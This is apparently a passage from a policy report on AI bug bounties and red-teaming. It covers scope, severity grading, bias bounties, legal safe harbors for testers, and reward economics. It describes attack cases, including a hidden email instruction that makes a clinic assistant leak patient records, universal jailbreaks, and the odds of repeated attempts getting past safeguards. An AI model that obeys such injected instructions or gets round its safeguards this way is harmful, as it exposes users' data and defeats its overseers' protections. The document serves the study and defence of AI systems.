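Longpre and colleagues point out that many AI bounties still exclude bias, unfairness and misinformation. The reasons vendors gave most often in the Edinburgh sample were that the report showed no real impact (eight vendors) or described expected behavior (seven). The usual explanation is that content problems are hard to reproduce, hard to patch and inherent in the product, but fewer vendors cited poor reproducibility (five) or argued that they could not patch the flaw (two).

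Google has explained its position in the most detail. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Jailbreaks are also hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to pay only the first person to report one. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them may be impossible. Brown and Jaycox added that staff sometimes could not reproduce bad behavior even from a clear video of it.

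Harmful outputs can be hard to reproduce, but so can prompt injections, and vendors manage to handle those. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents in its safety bounty if the attack works at least half the time. A sponsor could set a similar threshold for harmful content.

The argument about patching is weaker. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix either, yet most policies that mention it accept reports of it. A company can also deal with a flaw without repairing the model. Twitter responded to the bias in its cropping algorithm by showing most photos on its mobile timeline uncropped.

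The Edinburgh study takes its title from a phrase in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". For this reason, the rules state that Google should usually add protections instead of disabling the feature, and they offer rewards for reports of such risks. So if a risk is inherent to a feature, that is a reason to choose a different kind of fix, but a poor reason to refuse reports about it.

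Nobody needs to pay for a report that a user coaxed a chatbot into swearing at them. But excluding flaws that affect only the user's own session is a bad test when the user can use a dangerous answer to harm other people, or when the user is the victim, as with false medical advice. The test also fails for bias, since the person a system treats unfairly may never have used it.

The case for including content harms rests largely on the incidents. The study says most public incidents concern content safety, but it classes only 41% as discrimination, toxicity or misinformation. That is still a large share, especially as only about 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The database relies on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably overcounts misinformation and undercounts security flaws that companies fixed quietly. A count of incidents also cannot show that a bounty would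 have prevented them. The Edinburgh researchers recommend that vendors at least track content harms through a dedicated reporting channel, but they don't ask vendors to put these harms in scope.

A narrow definition of a qualifying flaw can remove most of the practical objections. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2026) describes a private program that pays for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions. Because OpenAI chose the questions in advance, its staff can check a claim without arguing about whether the content was harmful, but the program will miss any danger the questions don't cover. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

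A sponsor should probably pay for a report of a content harm if it identifies who could be hurt and includes a test that staff can repeat. The sponsor need not require a ready fix, as Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020. Other complaints about content can go to an unpaid channel, as long as someone reads and counts them.

### Grading severity

Severity grades determine which reports staff deal with first and usually the size of the reward. The Google abuse rules quoted above grade reports on a grid of impact and probability. Impact depends on the type of damage and the number of users at risk. Probability depends on what an attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. For an AI flaw, a sponsor also needs to know how often it appears on repeated tries and whether it carries over to other models. The table gives one possible scheme.

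| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Annoyance or embarrassment | Lost money, exposed data or unfair treatment | Injury, death or other damage that is hard to undo |
| Reach | Only the person typing | Some other people | Most users, or most members of one group |
| Ease of repetition | Under 10% of tries | 10% to 50% | Over 50% |
| Carry-over | This model only | The developer's other models | Other developers' models |

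It is safer to let harm set the highest grade a report can get than to add up points, because a rude joke that works every time on every model could score more points than a rare but deadly error. The grade should then drop by one step if at least two of the other criteria are low, but a criterion that nobody has tested should not count as low.

OpenAI's 50% threshold is easy to apply, but it would exclude some serious attacks. If an attack works on one try in ten and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries 25 times has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Ease of repetition is therefore better used to grade a report than to decide whether to accept it, unless the staff have too many reports to check.

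Reach needs to be judged carefully when the flaw is a bias. Twitter's contest gave more points to harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US nonprofit, argues that this discourages people from looking for harm to small groups such as trans people, according to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). The table therefore rates a flaw as high reach if it affects most members of one group, however small.

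The Gray Swan contest showed that flaws found in one model often affect others. Judging a flaw by whether it affects other models is most useful to a government or an industry body, which can warn the other developers.

Some biases can be graded more exactly. Kucenko and colleagues describe a scheme for predictive models in which a tester identifies a group that the model serves badly and submits a better model for that group. The sponsor checks the improvement on held-back data and can base the reward on the size of the group and of the improvement. If the group makes up 10% of cases and its error rate falls from 20% to 15%, the overall error rate falls by half a percentage point. In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automated search did better than those who relied on algorithms alone. The scheme cannot correct a bias that comes from unrepresentative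 data, and it again favors large groups.

### Two bounties for bias

Twitter's contest followed a September 2020 tweet by Colin Madland, a PhD student, who said the site's cropping algorithm favored his face over a Black colleague's. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter’s decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that users then tweeted their own tests, which drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets. Twitter confirmed the bias in its own study. It then gave outsiders the model and its code for a week in the summer of 2021 and offered $7,000 in prizes for five winners.

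The winning entry showed that the algorithm preferred faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, other entries showed that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and that it favored English over Arabic script in memes and lighter-skinned emojis over darker ones. Earlier debate had been mostly about race and gender, so the wider scope did produce new information. Twitter found the scoring rules the hardest part to write, because they had to be concrete enough to compare entries without excluding harms nobody had thought of. It planned to use the same rules in its internal risk assessments.

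The contest was fairly safe for Twitter, which had already published its own findings and begun to retire the algorithm. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, argued that the program mostly revealed "the impotence of regulators". In his view the algorithm was relatively unimportant, while the algorithms that ranked posts and targeted ads stayed closed. Twitter never held another public bias bounty. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in late 2024, they found only five bias bounty programs anywhere, all American, and Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI tool.

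The US Defense Department's first bias bounty, in early 2024, offered $24,000 for examples of an open-source chatbot treating legally protected groups unfairly in plausible military uses. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) quotes the brief, which adopted "the legal notion of bias", meaning a disproportionate impact on a protected class. This definition established which groups testers should check, but not how much evidence they needed.

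Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize and wrote about the contest as securingdev in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. He submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women, tended to assume that senior officers were men, and favored companies led by men with Anglo-Saxon names. When he asked it to choose people for a medical research project, it tended to pick young men even though the prompt called for a diverse group.

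Hoodlet also found the judging erratic. Reviewers rejected some findings because the model had hedged with words like "may" or "likely", including one in which it said women were likely to be caretakers in the home. They reclassified about a dozen others as "Not Applicable" after he asked them to correct the priority. The organizers also changed some rules before the final round. This is one competitor's account, though he had less reason than most to complain about the result. He credited the organizers with trying something new, since they had no existing categories for scoring bias.

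One of his tests shows why the rules should specify what evidence testers need. The model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which he calculated would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. If every choice were random, the odds would be about one in a billion. But this proves only that the model was consistent, since those three might have been the best candidates. To show bias, a tester has to change the protected characteristic, keep everything else the same and see whether the choice changes.

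Kucenko and colleagues could not find the second bias bounty that the department had promised. The department's later exercise on military medicine looked for bias, but with volunteers from the health service. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings included demographic bias, but gave no details (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*, 2025). The department planned to turn the results into datasets for testing future suppliers, which would make the findings useful even if the developers of the three models never fixed the flaws.

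### Three reports under two scopes

Suppose a company sells clinics an AI assistant that answers patients' emails and books their appointments. Three reports arrive:

1. An instruction hidden in an email makes the assistant send a patient's records to a stranger. It works in 12 of 20 tries.
2. The assistant gives women with chest pain later appointments than men. The tester sent 100 pairs of messages that differed only in the patient's sex. The woman got the later slot in 38 pairs and the man in 4. Another developer's model showed a similar gap.
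3. A tester gets the assistant to write an insulting poem about the clinic. It works in 19 of 20 tries, and on four other companies' models.

A narrow scope might cover only attacks that let an outsider read or change someone else's data. Staff would then accept the report of leaked records and close the other two. Under a broad scope covering any flaw likely to hurt someone, they would also accept the report of the appointment gap.

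On the scheme above, the leak gets a medium grade because it exposes private data, puts other patients at risk, and works more than half the time. The appointment gap gets a high grade because a delay in treating a heart attack can kill, and half of all patients are women. The poem gets a low grade, however reliably the trick works, because it does little harm. The narrow scope would reject the appointment gap, the most serious of the three reports, because it involves no attacker.

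The broad scope costs more to run. An engineer can confirm the leak in an afternoon, but confirming the appointment gap takes a clinician to judge whether there could be a medical reason for it, and someone to repeat the test with new messages. A company that cannot pay for this work should not advertise the broad scope.

### Signs of a badly drawn scope

The reasons for rejecting reports are more informative than the rejection rate, which is easy to measure but also easy to misread. In the first year of Google's AI bounty, about one in six of more than 140 reports led to a fix or other mitigation, and Brown and Jaycox note that the rate was similar across Google's other bounties. If staff reject most reports because they are wrong or duplicate earlier ones, the scope may be fine. If staff keep rejecting accurate reports of real problems as out of scope, testers and the sponsor disagree about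 what matters. Google had this disagreement over jailbreaks, which researchers kept finding and asking it to include. It planned to keep jailbreaks out of the bounty but give selected researchers grants to study them.

Public posting is a more serious sign, especially if the people posting tried the official channel first. Some testers will always prefer to post publicly, so a sponsor should ask those who do why they didn't report privately. Other warning signs are inconsistent decisions on similar reports and rules that change partway through, as in the Pentagon contest. These suggest that the sponsor has not decided what counts as a flaw.

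A scope can also be too narrow without testers complaining, because they read the rules and go elsewhere. To catch this, a sponsor can compare the reports it accepts with the problems that appear in customer complaints, news stories and incident databases. If customers mostly complain about false answers and the bounty has paid only for data leaks, the low number of reports about false answers doesn't indicate how common they are. A scope that is too broad produces a growing backlog, with serious reports waiting behind trivial ones. OpenAI tries to prevent this by excluding jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

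## Protecting testers from lawsuits and account bans

A company can invite people to report flaws while its terms of service forbid the testing needed to find them. The usual remedy is a safe harbor. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts.

### What a tester risks

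AI developers usually publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with their models. Anyone who breaks it also breaks the terms of service, and the company can then close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but the terms also cover honest research. For example, a tester who wants to find out whether a model will write hate speech has to ask for it, which the policy may prohibit.

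Account suspensions are the best documented risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, an image-generation company. Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, had reported that Midjourney's system plagiarized existing images. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the company banned him twice and added a threat of legal action to its terms, but he opened two more accounts and finished the work. Not everyone can do that, because a company may block a banned user's credit card and email address, and the lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars.

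The Copyright Office also describes a jailbreak study that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because Ernie worked best in Chinese and because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. The researchers ran only a small test on Ernie instead.

Testers are less likely to be sued than to lose an account, but replacing an account is easier than paying for a legal defense. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed their authorized access. Both prosecutors and companies can bring cases under it. It is not settled whether tricking a model with a prompt breaks this law. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the New York Times, alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

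Copyright law adds a second risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software is usually copyrighted too. Companies can sue violators, and a willful violation for "private financial gain" can be a crime, which might worry a tester who hopes to earn a bounty.

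Some material is illegal to produce even with a good motive, and child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly getting a model to generate such material can be a crime in some jurisdictions even during red-teaming, especially with images and video. Because the tester has to know what they are asking for, this is not strict liability, though people often call it that. Under strict liability, prosecutors need not prove any guilty state of mind.

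These risks affect what people choose to study. Longpre and colleagues report from informal discussions with other researchers that some test milder attacks than they otherwise would, stick to text instead of images, or share findings only with close contacts. Much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, partly because anyone can download them and test them without an account. Their sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it cannot show how much testing the risks prevent.

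### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI companies to adopt both kinds of safe harbor voluntarily. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their testing as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would say that the research was in good faith.

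The technical safe harbor is looser, because the company would only make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. But the company would also have to offer appeals, reinstate people it had wrongly suspended, and have independent reviewers consider applications for research access. It could not restrict a project on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. They could not disrupt the service or harm its users. A researcher who came across someone else's data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

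Both promises would cover research on any behavior that the usage policy forbids, including bias and jailbreaks as well as security holes. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal safe harbor was that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

They also compared seven companies' policies as of March 2024. The table combines their findings with a summary that some of them wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University. "No" means they found no evidence.

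| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explains suspensions | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and "academic model safety research" | No | Yes |
| Google | Security research only | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, with the company as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
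| Cohere | Permission to attack its models, but no explicit legal promise | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI expanded its safe harbor to cover academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, which suggests that a company can make such changes quickly when it wants to. The right to appeal was little help by itself. Midjourney had an appeals process, but the company suspended Southen without giving a reason, so he had little to argue against.

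### Developers' policies in 2026

Progress since then appears to have been modest. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. No later survey appears to cover all seven companies, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give some idea of the protection offered in 2026.

OpenAI relies heavily on testers it has chosen. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside red-teamers, commissions the work, and decides who gets it. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply separately to a program on safety and misuse. These testers have permission, but OpenAI controls who gets in. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression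 that knowing OpenAI employees helped applicants, and said developers sometimes never replied to people without connections.

Other testers have to rely on the bounty rules. OpenAI welcomes good-faith hackers on its disclosure page and refers them to its bug bounty for the detailed terms. The company's public bounty for safety problems mostly excludes jailbreaks, so anyone who wants to study jailbreaks without an invitation should look for an explicit promise of protection before starting.

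Anthropic defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, according to CyberScoop. Testers may do only the minimum needed to show that the vulnerability exists, and should not disclose it without notifying the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

These terms suit someone who has found a way to read another customer's files, but they fit a study of bias badly. Such a study may need hundreds of prompts to measure a difference in how a model treats men and women, and it may find none. A researcher could do nothing wrong and still fall outside the definition. At both companies, security testers seem to have clearer protection than people who study a model's behavior without an invitation.

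### What US law protects

In 2022, the US Justice Department adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. The policy made ordinary security testers much less afraid of federal prosecution. But the department can change it, and it does not stop companies from suing.

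It is also unclear how much AI research counts as "security research". For example, a test of whether a hiring tool favors men may involve no security flaw. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, pressed the department for guidance on AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the existing language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department had not clarified this by early 2026.

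Researchers have also sought protection under copyright law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in 2023 a petitioner asked for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discrimination and harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

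Opponents included an association of app makers, representatives of copyright owners, and the organizations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They thought the exemption was too broad, and the disc organizations feared it would cover any disc player with AI in it. They also argued that the researchers' real problem was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to change.

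The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with this last argument and recommended in October 2024 that the Librarian refuse the exemption. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but concluded that the obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption would not stop a company from closing an account, and her report quotes Longpre and colleagues making the same point about legal safe harbors.

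She also found that most of the testing probably did not break section 1201 in the first place. The researchers had named three barriers:

- **Accounts.** A password system does control access to a work. But a banned tester who opens a new account enters a valid password, and most federal district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention. Breaking into the login system could be.
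- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can make in a given time. Testers can stay within them by waiting longer between requests, as OpenAI's own documentation explains.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts get through. The safeguards therefore do not control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the law requires.

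The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, stressed that the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

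The supporters didn't get the exemption, but the Register's legal opinion is still useful to testers. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* take much the same view. If a company threatens to sue under section 1201 over a jailbreak, the tester can cite the Register's reasoning. A court could still disagree, since she called the record she worked from limited. She also considered only systems that people use online, so her findings offer little help to someone who has to break encryption to test the AI in a car or a television. Her findings also don't apply to claims under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

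In the round now under way, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Security researchers should therefore keep their exemption until October 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. It is unclear whether any of the ten covers AI research. The last petition failed, and a new one would probably need an example of a study that section 1201 itself prevented to succeed.

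Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. Klyman and colleagues noted in June 2024 that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but did not yet do the same for AI safety researchers. As of December 2026, no federal law appears to close this gap.

### HackerOne's standard promise

With the law unclear, HackerOne (2026) launched a private alternative on January 20, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Its customers can add this standard promise to their programs. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

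HackerOne's AI safe harbor covers people who probe a model's behavior, bypass its safeguards or look for unintended output, whether or not the result is a security flaw. The company's older safe harbor, from 2022, was for testing ordinary software. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* documentation, new programs get the older version by default but have to opt in to the AI version. A program that has opted in can only switch it off through HackerOne.

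HackerOne's standards handle disputes better than those of many individual companies. Under them, a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides cannot agree, they should refer to established best practices. But the documentation does not provide for an arbitrator, so a stubborn company might still impose its own decision.

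Authorizing testers can also benefit the company. HackerOne points out that under some privacy laws, authorization may help distinguish a tester's access to data from a breach the company would have to report.

Adopting the safe harbor does not change a program's scope, so a company could display the AI safe harbor badge while its rules still exclude the models that testers most want to examine. The announcement also does not cover suspended accounts, apart from the limited exemptions from the terms of service. This is a serious gap because suspensions are the more common problem.

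HackerOne's safe harbor is a private promise, so it binds only the companies that adopt it, and it covers only AI systems they own or control. Suppose the clinic assistant from the previous section runs on a model rented from a larger developer. If the company selling the assistant adopts the safe harbor, it can no longer sue a tester who follows the rules. The model's developer can still sue, and so can a patient whose records the tester sees by accident, though the seller can confirm that it authorized the work.

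A company also cannot grant immunity from prosecution. Its permission should still help a tester accused under the CFAA, because that offense depends on a lack of authorization, but it does not help a tester who has generated illegal images. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for this kind of testing, and note that a guarantee may require a statute.

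### People who only claim to be researchers

The main objection to safe harbors is that people who want to misuse a model will call themselves researchers.

A legal safe harbor would be hard for malicious users to abuse because the protection depends on what someone did, which they may have to prove in court. A fraudster who used a jailbreak to write scam emails could not show that he had reported the flaw promptly and harmed nobody. Even if he reported it afterwards to cover himself, the scams would still have broken the rules. Companies therefore give up little by promising not to sue people who meet the conditions.

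The technical safe harbor is harder to defend, because a company has to decide what to do while the account is still active. If it waits to see whether a user reports a flaw, a malicious user may by then have the dangerous answer. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to address this problem.

One option is pre-registration, in which researchers explain their project before they start. A university or nonprofit could vet the researchers so that the developer does not pick its own critics. Each of these organizations would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. But hobbyists without an institution could find it hard to register, and a developer could choose only friendly partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

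The other is independent review of suspensions. The company blocks suspicious accounts as usual, but a researcher who thinks the decision was wrong can appeal to someone outside the company. This barely weakens the company's defenses, since the account can stay closed during the appeal. But the researcher has to wait, and if the review takes two months, the company may have replaced the model by then, so the process needs a deadline.

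Together, these measures probably deal with the objection for most testing. They would let known researchers work without interruption and give everyone else a way to regain access. They are less convincing for testing that involves knowledge such as how to make a biological weapon, where a single vetting mistake could be disastrous. A private program like OpenAI's biosafety bounty is a safer choice for that work. This judgment rests on reasoning, as there seem to be no published figures on how many impostors either measure lets through.

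Longpre and colleagues argue that strict enforcement also discourages honest researchers from studying the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. People planning crimes have less reason than researchers to care about losing an account.

### Clauses to include and wording to avoid

The table lists what a tester should look for in a safe harbor. Most of the phrases in the last column are typical wording rather than quotations from particular companies.

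| Subject | Useful | Close to worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The company will not threaten or bring legal action, and authorizes the testing under computer-crime and copyright law | The company "does not intend" to sue |
| Terms of service | The safe harbor overrides any term that conflicts with it | All other terms still apply |
| Flaws covered | Any behavior the usage policy forbids | Security vulnerabilities only |
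| Good faith | Both sides apply a published standard, and an outsider settles disputes | The company has "final and sole discretion" |
| Mistakes | An honest effort to follow the rules is enough | Any breach of the rules ends the protection |
| Accounts | The company gives reasons, allows an independent appeal by a set date, and reinstates researchers | No mention of accounts |
| Publication | The tester may publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days | The tester needs the company's consent |
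| Later changes | Testing already done stays protected | The company may withdraw protection at any time |

The phrase "final and sole discretion" weakens a policy's protections the most, because it lets the company cancel every other promise after seeing the results. Anthropic's and Meta's policies both contained these words in 2024, so testers should check whether the current versions still do.

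Some protections cover testers who break the rules by mistake. GitHub, the code-hosting company, protects "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty rules and promises not to report them to the police. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a model clause from five government agencies that requires only a "good-faith effort to comply". It contrasts this clause with a draft law in Latvia, where the protection took no account of intent. Under a rule like that, a careful tester who accidentally caused an outage could lose protection as easily as someone who caused one deliberately.

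Small changes to a definition can matter too. IBM (2025) protects research that testers carry out so as to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". This closely follows the Justice Department's definition, except that the department does not mention harm to the company. A truthful paper about a serious flaw could harm IBM's reputation, and testers cannot rule out that IBM would count this as harm. A sponsor that borrows the wording should specify that harm to the company means only harm to its systems and data.

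GitHub also promises not to give a tester's name to a third party without written permission. This promise is worth copying, especially for products built on another company's model, because that company may want to know who has been attacking the model.

Finally, the policy should state that the safe harbor does not cover material that is illegal to create, and that testers must not try to produce it. Otherwise a volunteer could take a promise to protect testing of "any behavior the usage policy forbids" literally and commit a crime. A sponsor that needs to test safeguards against such material should first get legal clearance from the authorities.

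## Setting the reward

A safe harbor makes testing less risky, but testers still have to decide whether the work is worth their time. A sponsor can estimate the reward that would persuade them and use the same calculation to find how much money legal protection saves.

### The break-even reward

Someone who works for a bounty bears the cost of every attempt but collects only on the successful ones, so the reward has to cover the failures too. For a tester who cares only about money, the smallest reward worth working for is:

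(cost of the work + expected legal loss) ÷ chance of payment

The expected legal loss is the cost of legal trouble multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a tester plans to spend 60 hours on a system and values her time at $80 an hour, or $4,800 in total. She sees a 3% chance of a $50,000 legal bill, so her expected legal loss is $1,500. If she has a 15% chance of being paid, she needs a reward of at least $6,300 ÷ 0.15 = $42,000. If the sponsor removes the legal risk, the minimum falls to $4,800 ÷ 0.15 = $32,000.

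A safe harbor that removes an expected legal loss of $1,500 per attempt lowers the necessary reward by $10,000, because the tester runs the legal risk on every attempt but is paid for only about one in seven. If her chance of payment were only 5%, the same protection would lower the reward by $30,000. A safe harbor therefore lowers each reward the most when a sponsor asks for something that few testers will find.

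The formula probably understates the value of legal protection. Most people would rather avoid a small chance of a ruinous bill than accept fair compensation for it, so a student without savings might refuse the work at $42,000 but take it at $32,000 with a safe harbor. Still, legal protection can replace only part of the money, because a tester who faces no legal risk still needs to be paid for 60 hours of work.

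The sponsor also influences the chance of payment. The tester's 15% chance might be the product of a 50% chance of finding a flaw, a 50% chance that nobody reports it first, and a 60% chance that the sponsor accepts a valid report. If clearer rules raised the chance of acceptance to 90%, her overall chance would be 22.5%, and the break-even reward would fall from $42,000 to $28,000.

Clearer rules lower the break-even reward from $42,000 to $28,000, a bigger drop than the safe harbor produces. A sponsor paying the break-even reward still spends $6,300 per attempt on average (15% of $42,000, or 22.5% of $28,000), but it gets more accepted reports for the same total. A safe harbor cuts the average cost of an attempt to $4,800, because the sponsor no longer has to compensate testers for a risk that it largely created itself.

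### Ways to pay

A bounty is only one way to pay testers. The main designs encourage different behavior:

| Design | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same sum for every valid flaw | Many reports, mostly of flaws that are easy to find | Nobody has a reason to spend weeks on a serious flaw |
| Payment by severity | Looking for serious flaws and demonstrating the harm | Testers exaggerate, and argue about grades |
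| Payment to the first finder only | Fast reporting | Others do the same work for nothing |
| Fixed fee for an agreed piece of work | Thorough coverage, including dull parts of the system | Testers have little reason to go beyond the agreement |
| Retainer (regular pay for being available) | Learning the system well and retesting it after fixes | Testers may go easy on a client they want to keep |
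| Grant | Slow or uncertain research, including new methods | The funder may never receive a usable finding |
| Credit or access to models | Participation by academics and hobbyists | People who need the income stay away |

A sponsor that pays a fee, retainer or grant bears the risk that testers will find nothing, while a bounty shifts that risk to the testers. This matters most when finding nothing would itself be useful. For example, the seller of the clinic assistant described earlier might want to know whether it gives men and women equally early appointments. A bounty would pay only for evidence of a gap, so a careful tester who found none would earn nothing, and the seller might never learn of the result. A fixed fee for sending several hundred matched pairs of messages would give the seller an answer either way.

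Bounties work better when the sponsor doesn't know where to look and can easily check a claim. Many sponsors combine designs. Google, for example, publishes maximum rewards for each type of flaw, and its reviewers raise or lower the payment based on factors such as report quality. It also occasionally gives grants to selected researchers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

OpenAI offers much more for security vulnerabilities than for other flaws. In March 2025, it raised its top security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its rewards again in November 2026. The base for an exceptional critical finding is still at most $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. An ordinary critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base of up to $30,000. Rewards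 lower down the scale rose more, with the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupling on average.

A multiplier for high-quality reports pays testers to include a reliable demonstration, which saves engineers' time. A five-tier loyalty program gives larger bonuses to testers in higher tiers. Short campaigns have their own bonus pools for testing new features.

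On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it is also planning an internal security sprint in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will join OpenAI's own teams in using its models to attack its defenses. The sprint gives the outsiders a view of the systems that bounty hunters lack, but OpenAI chooses who takes part.

The safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents and other AI-specific flaws, pays far less. Its maximum was $7,500 when it opened, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Actual payments may be much smaller. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewarded flaws and a recent average payment of $250, the program's minimum. At $80 an hour, that covers about three hours of work. The essay says the figures are most likely low because the systems are robust, but it also considers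 low awareness and a reluctance to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the program permanent. It pays the full sum only for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the whole set of questions, but may pay smaller awards for partial successes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic also gives participants free access to a model with its latest safeguards. Both companies vet applicants and require a nondisclosure agreement.

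The last column of the next table shows how likely payment must be for each top reward to cover, on average, the $4,800 of work in the earlier example, assuming no legal risk.

| Program | Top reward | What earns it | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | About $172,000 | An exceptional critical vulnerability | 3% |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak | 10% |
| Anthropic, model safety | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak | 14% |
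| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | A severe AI-specific flaw | 64% |

These percentages make the programs look more generous than they are, since most payments are below the maximum and a universal jailbreak may take far more than 60 hours. But they show why a professional who could work on any of the four would probably not choose the safety bounty.

### What Anthropic's bounties found

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from its tests of constitutional classifiers, which are AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a version it had not yet released. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom 183 became active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

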